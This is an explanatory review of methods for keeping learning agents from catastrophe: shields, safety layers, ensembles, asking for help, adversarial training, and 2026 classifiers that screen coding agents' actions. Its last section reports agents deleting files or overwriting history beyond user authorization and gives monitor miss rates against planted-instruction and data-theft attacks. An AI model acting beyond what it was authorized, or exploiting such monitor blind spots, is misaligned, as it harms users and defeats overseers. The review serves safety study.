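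In one example, an agent controls the valve of a water tank that must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. After each change, the valve has to keep its new setting for three seconds, so opening it can add up to six litres before the agent can close it again. At 93 litres this is still safe, because the level reaches at most 99. At 94 litres it could reach 100, so the shield keeps the valve closed. Closing the valve could lower the level by three litres, so the shield doesn't allow it at 3 litres or below.

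A shield therefore avoids the problem of acting too late. A HIRL overseer might see nothing wrong with opening a valve on a tank that isn't full, but the shield blocks the action three seconds before the tank would overflow. The same calculation would make a shielded car near a cliff brake while it still had room to stop.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield never lets the agent break the rule if the abstraction is correct. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if no later actions could guarantee that the agent obeys the rule in every environment consistent with the abstraction.

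The shield's guarantee holds only if the abstraction is correct. For example, if the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, which could add 9 litres and overflow the tank.

The researchers tested shields in two grid worlds, a simple driving simulation, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Computing a shield took at most two seconds in the tests with a reported time. In the driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The car's shield used a simple warning for any wall within 60 pixels. This distance is enough because the car moves 3 pixels and can turn up to 7.5 degrees per step, so it needs only about 23 pixels to turn parallel to a wall straight ahead.

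In Seaquest, the shield made the agent's submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. Intrinsic fear's five-move warning probably came too late to prevent the submarine from running out of oxygen. The shield also stopped the submarine from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent never broke either rule, and its score stayed about the same. But the shield did not cover collisions with fish, because nobody had written a rule against them.

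The shield also had an advantage over a Blocker because the researchers gave it the oxygen level directly from the game's internal state, so it did not have to find the level in an image. An unfamiliar image cannot confuse a shield that receives exact measurements. But if a car has to recognize pedestrians with a camera, the rule "never hit a pedestrian" depends on a learned detector, and the proof does not cover that detector's mistakes.

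Alshiekh and colleagues called the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method but considered it unavoidable. Krasowski and colleagues likewise conclude that safety cannot be proven for systems without a model to check actions against. Researchers have since tried to learn that model, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This saves engineers work, but errors in a learned model can weaken the safety guarantee.

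### Making the smallest correction

Neither a Blocker nor a shield that chooses from a list suits continuous actions such as steering. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced a *safety layer* for such actions. Engineers choose measurable quantities, such as the temperature in a data centre or a robot's distance from a wall, and set a limit for each. The safety layer predicts how an action will change these *safety signals* and, if necessary, adjusts the action just enough to keep them within the limits.

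The prediction comes from a small neural network, which outputs a vector $g(s)$ that describes how strongly each part of the action affects the signal in state $s$. If $c(s)$ is the current reading, the next one is approximately

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s) \cdot a.$$

This formula is linear in the action $a$, so finding the nearest safe action takes only simple arithmetic. If the agent proposes $a$ and the limit is $C$, the layer computes

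$$u = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)\cdot a - C}{g(s)\cdot g(s)}\right), \qquad a_{\text{safe}} = a - u\,g(s).$$

Suppose a data centre is at 24 °C with a limit of 25 °C, and the agent proposes to save power by slowing its fans by 0.8 units and its pumps by 0.4. Slowing the fans by one unit warms the room by 2 °C, and slowing the pumps by one unit warms it by 1 °C, so $g = (2, 1)$. The proposal would raise the temperature by 2 °C to 26 °C, one degree too high. The correction factor is $u = 1/5 = 0.2$, and the safe action is $(0.8 - 0.4,\ 0.4 - 0.2) = (0.4, 0.2)$, which raises the temperature by exactly 1 °C. A Blocker with a fixed replacement might have run the fans at full speed instead.

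The network learns from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. People don't have to label them, because the sensors record the result of each action. Random actions can break the limits, so in these experiments an episode ended whenever they did. In a real plant, Dalal and colleagues would set the limits conservatively and have a less efficient backup controller take over when the system reached them. The data therefore need not include a catastrophe, but only because the backup controller is already in place.

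Varied data mattered more than accurate predictions. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the signals better but the safety layer performed worse. Low error on test data was therefore a poor guide to safety, as it was for the Blocker in Road Runner.

The researchers tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent moved a ball toward a changing target without leaving a box, and in the other two it flew a spaceship between walls. With the safety layer, the agent never broke a limit in ten runs per task. The published counts of violations come from a test episode after each training episode. Agents that received a penalty near the walls kept hitting them, although the researchers tried six sizes of penalty zone. Agents with the safety layer also learned faster, and only they learned the spaceship tasks.

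These results are not a guarantee, because the formula gives the smallest correction only if the linear prediction is right, a safe action exists and at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues argued that the last condition is reasonable for avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest.

The safety layer also predicts only one step ahead, so the researchers set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries to leave room for momentum. The spaceship's margin was 0.05 in a corridor of width 1. A fixed margin works only up to a certain speed, because a fast vehicle needs far more room to stop than a slow one. A shield can account for speed if its abstraction includes it, but the safety layer's margin has to be large enough for every speed the system may reach.

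### The five designs compared

The strength of each guarantee depends on how much the designers know before training starts. Shielding is the only method with a proof of safety, and it requires both a formal rule and a correct model. The methods that work from camera images with less prior knowledge are supported only by test results.

| Method | Source of knowledge | When and how it acts | Guarantee | Test environment |
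|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety module (Hilleli and El-Yaniv) | Labelled examples of deliberately good and bad driving, plus two hours of demonstrations | Takes over the steering once the car's state looks unsafe | None | Racing game |
| Collision predictor (Kahn and colleagues) | The robot's own crashes, preferably slow ones | Slows down or steers away one to two seconds ahead | None | Simulated and real drones, real model car |
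| Intervention-aided learning (Wang and colleagues) | Takeovers by a human or simulated overseer | Overseer takes over during training, and the agent learns to avoid needing it | None | Simulated and real drones |
| Shielding (Alshiekh and colleagues) | A formal rule and a model of the environment | Rules out actions before a violation becomes unavoidable | The agent never breaks the rule if the model is correct | Grid worlds, simulated car, Seaquest, water tank |
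| Safety layer (Dalal and colleagues) | Sensor limits and 1,000 episodes of random actions | Corrects an action if the next reading would exceed a limit | Smallest safe correction if the linear prediction is right and only one limit applies | Simulated ball and spaceship |

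## Can a detector recognize a catastrophe unlike any in its training data?

Suppose a car's detector has learned from collisions with pedestrians in one town. It may then meet a *new instance* of that danger, such as another pedestrian on a familiar street; a *new layout*, such as a pedestrian at a junction in another town; or a *new kind* of danger, such as a flooded underpass. A detector that copes with new instances can still fail in a new layout, so a test result means little unless we know which of the three the test contained.

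### What the early experiments tested

Most early tests contained only new instances or new layouts.

| Experiment | What was new in the test | Grade of novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong Blocker (Saunders and colleagues) | The agent, but not the forbidden zone | New instance | Stopped every attempt |
| Safety network in a racing game (Hilleli and El-Yaniv) | Other moments on a track from the training data | New instance | 45% fewer accidents |
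| Early Road Runner Blocker (Saunders and colleagues) | The Coyote catching the player in a corner of the screen | New layout | Let the deaths through |
| Collision predictors (McAllister and colleagues) | A different building | New layout | About a third of crashes still happened when human help was scarce |

Lipton and colleagues likewise trained and tested each fear model within a single game. Seaquest contains two quite different dangers, fish and lack of oxygen, but the agent encountered both during training. None of these experiments kept one kind of danger out of the training data and introduced it afterwards. That would have been easy to do, for example by training a Seaquest Blocker on collisions alone and then testing it with an empty oxygen tank.

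There is no clear line between a new layout and a new kind of danger. A person watching Road Runner would recognize the death in the corner as the usual kind, only in a different place. But for a network that classifies images by their appearance, the scene may have differed from the training images almost as much as an entirely new danger would.

### Lava in a new place

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested new layouts directly in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. The group included Evans, one of HIRL's designers. Their first test used 5 × 5 grids, each with one lava square and one goal square. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on the lava. If it did neither within 50 moves, the episode ended with a reward of zero. The researchers counted stepping on the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as a harmless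 failure.

The agents trained on a limited set of layouts until they stopped improving. They then had a single attempt at each unseen layout, without further learning. The agent saw the whole grid in one version of the task, but only the 3 × 3 area around it in the other, where it uncovered the rest by moving.

An ordinary DQN kept stepping into the lava in unseen layouts, even after training on 1,000 others. A plausible explanation is that the network tied its values to the whole picture, including the position of the goal, so it could assign the wrong value to a familiar danger when the rest of the picture was new. The network had probably encountered lava in those positions during training. If all 25 squares are open, there are only 80 ways to stand directly beside the lava, and 1,000 random layouts would put lava on each square about 40 times.

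Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was a HIRL-style blocker that needed no human. While the DQN trained, the program stored every state and action, labelled by whether the agent had landed in the lava, and a separate network then learned to predict the label. In the unseen layouts, the program checked the DQN's highest-valued action first and moved to the next highest whenever the blocker's score was too high. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended, whereas HIRL's action pruning would let the least dangerous action through.

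The other remedy was an *ensemble* of nine DQNs, trained separately from different random starting weights. The program averaged their Q-values and took the action with the highest average. Averaging helps as long as the networks make different mistakes. In one unseen layout with lava to the agent's left, eight networks steered away from it, but the ninth ranked "left" highest. If the eight had valued that move at −0.6 and the ninth at +0.9, the average would have been −0.43, and the agent would have gone elsewhere.

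Both remedies significantly reduced catastrophes, including when the agents had trained on very few layouts, but neither eliminated them. With more than 100 training layouts, the DQN with a blocker also solved fewer unseen grids than the DQN without one. Kenton and colleagues suspected false positives, which can end an episode that the agent would have solved. They considered the lower solve rate acceptable because, in real use, avoiding catastrophes matters far more than solving most levels.

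Seeing the whole grid helped the agents reach the goal but made little difference to how often they hit the lava. That makes sense, because the 3 × 3 view already contains any lava the agent could step on next.

This result favours blockers, but the case was easy because the lava looked the same in every grid, the agent had stepped on it many times in training, and each catastrophe came one move after the mistake.

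### A jump that cannot be undone

The second test used CoinRun, a game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava, which cut training from 256 million steps to 10 million. They trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, and combined each group of five by majority vote or by averaging.

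The ensembles fell into the lava about as often as single agents did, with a slight improvement at 10 training levels and no significant improvement with more levels. Dropout did worse than the ordinary agent. The researchers reported no blocker in CoinRun, so the experiment doesn't show how one would have performed there.

A blocker trained as in the grids would probably have done poorly in CoinRun, where the fatal action is a jump and the agent lands in the lava a few steps later, unable to change course in mid-air. Labels attached to the last action before the lava would train the blocker to intervene when the agent is already falling. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this delay made CoinRun's dangers harder to generalize about.

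The comparison does not isolate the effect of the delay, however. CoinRun also has more complicated images, and the researchers used a different learning algorithm and five agents instead of nine. In the grids, an agent lost 1 point for touching lava and nothing for running out of time. In CoinRun, both outcomes ended the episode with a reward of −5, so an agent, or an ensemble of such agents, had little reason to stay put when facing a jump it could not judge.

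Since the ensemble could not prevent the falls, the researchers asked whether it could predict them, so that the agent could call for help. Each of the five agents estimates the value of the current state. The researchers combined the average of the estimates, $\mu$, with their standard deviation, $\sigma$, into a warning score:

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each part. With $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 1$, low values and strong disagreement both raise the score. If the agents estimate 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0, the score is about −3.9. If they estimate 5, 1, 4, −2 and 2, it is about 0.4. With any threshold between these two scores, the agent would call for help only in the second case.

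In one run on each of 1,000 unseen levels, disagreement improved the warnings when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and had to predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less for falls within ten steps, and even less for agents trained on more levels. Predicting a fall ten steps ahead was much harder with every score the researchers used.

In CoinRun, a warning one step ahead comes too late to help, because the agent is already in the air and a human who takes over can't change where it lands. The alarm would have to go off before the jump, but prediction worked less well at that longer range.

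### An alarm for unfamiliar states

A detector that cannot recognize a new danger might still recognize that a situation is unfamiliar. Saunders and colleagues relied on this when they proposed that the human overseer could take breaks. They added that in some environments the human need not even be on call, because the program can block any action that seems to lead somewhere new and the human can review it later. This could work for software that manages files, but not for a moving car, which has to act before a human could review the action.

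Requiring the alarm to have no false negatives leaves the same problem, because the alarm is also a detector and has to work on inputs that nobody has collected. Its task is simpler in one way, since it does not have to identify the danger. But it needs some measure of how different two states are, and an obvious measure, such as how much of the screen changes, can mislead. In Road Runner, the player's move to the corner changes a much smaller part of the screen than a harmless change of background colour does.

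*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) starts from a choice between two actions that an agent has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes them. No algorithm can guarantee a good outcome here, so a detector cannot recognize a new kind of danger without outside help or some assumption about how new situations relate to old ones.

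Plaut and colleagues used both, a mentor who can answer questions and an assumption they call *local generalization*. Let $x$ be the present situation, $x'$ an earlier one in which the agent asked the mentor, and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy. If $\mu(x, y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $y$ in situation $x$, the assumption is

$$\left|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

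Reusing the mentor's answer from a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again. The added risk grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations, and the constant $L$ sets the maximum rate.

Suppose $L = 0.1$ and the nearest earlier question was 0.02 away. Reusing the answer then adds at most 0.002 to the risk of a catastrophe. Over 1,000 such steps, this could leave an agent with only a 13% chance of avoiding catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. An agent that will run for longer therefore needs a stricter standard for what counts as familiar. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink toward zero. Plaut and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for learnable mentor policies, in which the *total* added risk shrinks toward zero.

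The 2025 paper extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Its agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and never gets a reset, yet it eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor, while the rate at which it asks questions falls to zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a limited number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about each one, but an agent driving a car can't ask about every possible camera image.

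The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the agent's total shortfall after $T$ steps grows in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

which makes the average shortfall per step proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Leaving constants aside, bringing that average down to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps if $n = 1$ and 10 billion if $n = 4$, as in Cart-Pole. For the 25,200 numbers in the Blocker's image, it would take a number of steps with more than 50,000 digits. A compact description of the scene would help enormously, but then the result depends on what the description leaves out.

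The assumption can also fail. A wet road and a road covered in black ice may look almost the same to a camera, though a careful driver would treat them very differently. If the agent measures distance by how similar images are, it has no reason to ask for help on the ice. A temperature sensor could distinguish the two roads, but someone has to think of installing it. The theory therefore allows an agent to survive a new kind of danger as long as the danger is far from everything familiar by the measure the agent uses.

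### Looking for failures in advance

Another approach is to find unfamiliar dangers before the agent encounters them in practice. In Christiano's 2016 model, a judge can assess invented episodes as well as real ones, which allows an exhaustive search. Before each real episode, the program runs the agent in every possible environment. If a run ends in catastrophe, the program adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again.

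The procedure is certain to finish if the agent is a competent learner, because the agent learns from each catastrophe the search finds and needs only a limited number of them to learn the best policy that avoids catastrophe. But the search can be enormous. Even if the environment could do only one of two things at each of 100 steps, there would be about $10^{30}$ possible sequences, and checking them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

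Christiano's less demanding substitute was a game between the agent and an adversary, a second learner that acts as the environment. The adversary wins if the episode ends in catastrophe. Each win goes into the agent's training data as a failure and into the adversary's as a success, so both improve. The real episode begins only after the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row. The hope is that if a skilled adversary cannot produce a catastrophe, the real environment will not either.

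People can also act as the adversary. The HIRL researchers proposed a *red team* that would make up difficult cases for a Blocker, such as offensive messages for a chatbot's Blocker or staged dangerous driving on a closed circuit. The team could produce only dangers its members thought of, but these could include dangers the agent would not reach until much later in training, which would let the Blocker take over from the human sooner.

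Christiano thought the adversarial game had serious problems and could not work alone. In 2018 he illustrated why by supposing that it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand times as much computing power would find only about ten more. The real world is far more complex than any training procedure and will keep producing failures that the search did not find.

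He considered two further techniques. *Verification* means trying to prove that no input can make a system behave badly, which requires a precise definition of bad behavior. He suggested using a slow but trustworthy model of the human overseer to provide that definition. *Transparency* means examining how a system works internally to see when it would fail.

Christiano's main reason for hope concerned what he called *malign* failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. Training shapes only the parts of a network that are active during training, so a part that never runs on the training data cannot have become intelligent. A malign failure therefore has to rely on parts that were already active in training. An inspector could look for it while the system runs on ordinary data, without having to imagine the situation that would trigger it. Christiano compared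 this to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Tests would show only that the humans are obedient problem-solvers, but a look inside their heads might reveal that they obey because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw an escape.

Rohin Shah doubted that any of these techniques could provide guarantees. Adversarial training would have to find every possible failure, and even if it did, nobody would have a strong argument that it had. Verification needs a specification that people cannot write down, and consulting a model of the overseer instead would take a lot of resources. Transparency would catch some failures, but probably could not show all of them in a form people understand. Shah also thought the argument about malign failures assumed that AI systems will not generalize well beyond their training data. Christiano replied that he assumed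 only that the intelligent parts must do something during training, and Shah accepted the clarification.

Shah and Christiano disagreed about how many consultations verification would take. Shah expected a guarantee to require orders of magnitude more consultations than training, and expected the ratio to grow in more complex environments. Christiano thought verification could require far fewer when the safety rule is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. Pong fits his description, since keeping a paddle out of one zone is far simpler than winning, but driving without hitting anyone fits it less well.

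Even if Christiano was right about malign failures, his argument offers little help with catastrophe detectors. A Blocker can miss an unfamiliar kind of death without using its intelligence against anyone, and inspecting its behaviour on familiar images may not reveal this weakness. Christiano himself said that his optimism depended on focusing only on malign failures.

### A filter for violent stories

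Christiano later proposed a project to see how far adversarial training could go. The nonprofit Redwood Research carried it out and published the results in 2022 as *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had one language model continue short stories and trained another as a classifier to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. They used fictional injuries as a substitute for catastrophes because ordinary people can recognize them easily.

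On 100,033 new examples from the usual source, the classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries. At its extremely strict threshold, a score of about 0.002, it also rejected roughly a quarter of harmless continuations. This barely affected the quality of the stories because the system can keep drawing new continuations until the classifier accepts one, as Ziegler explained in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022). An agent that has to act at a particular moment often doesn't have other options to try.

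Contractors then tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers added the successful ones to its training data. After three rounds with different methods, contractors took 26 minutes to find a new failure with a tool that suggested word changes, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The remaining failures tended to be less blatant. In one, a character jumps to her death and the final sentence shows her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he had died too.

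The ordinary test showed hardly any of this. The classifier missed two injuries before adversarial training and two or three after each round. Testing on new instances could not show whether the classifier had become better at handling unusual ones. The adversaries had limits too. When members of the research team attacked the classifier themselves, they used different tricks from the contractors' and found more blatant failures, including direct injuries. All of these attacks still involved injuries in stories, so Ziegler and colleagues tested known dangers in strange wording rather than new kinds of danger.

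### Screening the actions of coding agents

By 2026, companies were using classifiers to check the actions of AI agents that write software and run commands. Like HIRL's Blocker, these classifiers sit between the agent and its environment. The Pong Blocker was trained only on 20,000 labelled frames, but the newer classifiers are language models that follow written instructions and can draw on what they learned from text, so they may recognize a danger without having been given a labelled example of it.

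Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes such a system. A fast first check is tuned to block too much rather than too little. Anything it flags goes to a slower check, which reasons about the action before deciding. Both apply more than twenty default rules, such as not sending internal data to outside services. They receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot get an action approved.

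Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The fast check missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%. The slower check accounts for most of the misses, but it also cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. Saunders and colleagues faced the same trade-off when setting their threshold, but designers of a commercial product settle it differently from researchers aiming for zero catastrophes.

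In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. This problem did not arise in HIRL, which defined a catastrophic action as one that is unacceptable under any circumstances. By contrast, whether deleting files is a disaster depends on what the user wants.

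Outside tests give some idea of how well such a classifier handles attacks its developers have not seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on others Anthropic never had access to. The improved version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement therefore carried over to new attacks, though these came from the same testers and fell into the same three broad groups: general failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

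OpenAI also tested Auto-review, the equivalent check for its programming agent Codex, on artificial cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's wishes, 99.3% of attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and 96.1% of covertly malicious actions.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an independent test, found far higher miss rates for actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The researchers recorded what each product's checker received, then resubmitted the same actions with an explicit statement of what was allowed.

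| Agent | Unauthorized actions | Missed | Missed with the statement | Authorized actions blocked | Blocked with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The test covered few actions and concentrated on the weakness Anthropic had identified, so these miss rates don't apply to dangerous actions in general. But they show how much a published miss rate depends on the choice of test cases.

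A more capable checker did not solve the problem. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex and Qwen Code missed as many actions as before. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block. In one set of 224, it wrongly blocked 134 authorized actions, up from 23. Giving the checkers more information about the files and systems involved did not reduce misses overall either. The miss rate was 58% without this information and 59% with it. The checkers lacked information about what the user had allowed. Once they had it, they missed fewer actions and wrongly blocked fewer.

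Calling a human remains the usual fallback. Claude Code hands over to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, which also gives an agent far less time to search for a gap than the millions of frames the Road Runner agent had. But the theory of asking for help assumes a mentor who pays attention, and Anthropic found that people often do not. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. Only 13.6% rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so a detector that calls for help too often can make the human less likely to catch a dangerous action.

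None of these tests measured how well the classifiers recognize a new kind of danger. Anyone who writes a test case already has a danger in mind, and a developer can add a rule against it as soon as the test exposes a gap. Researchers can leave one danger out of a small Blocker's training data. But a large language model's training text covers fires, floods, data theft and most other dangers that people know about, so it is hard to find one that is certainly new to the model and that a human judge can still recognize.
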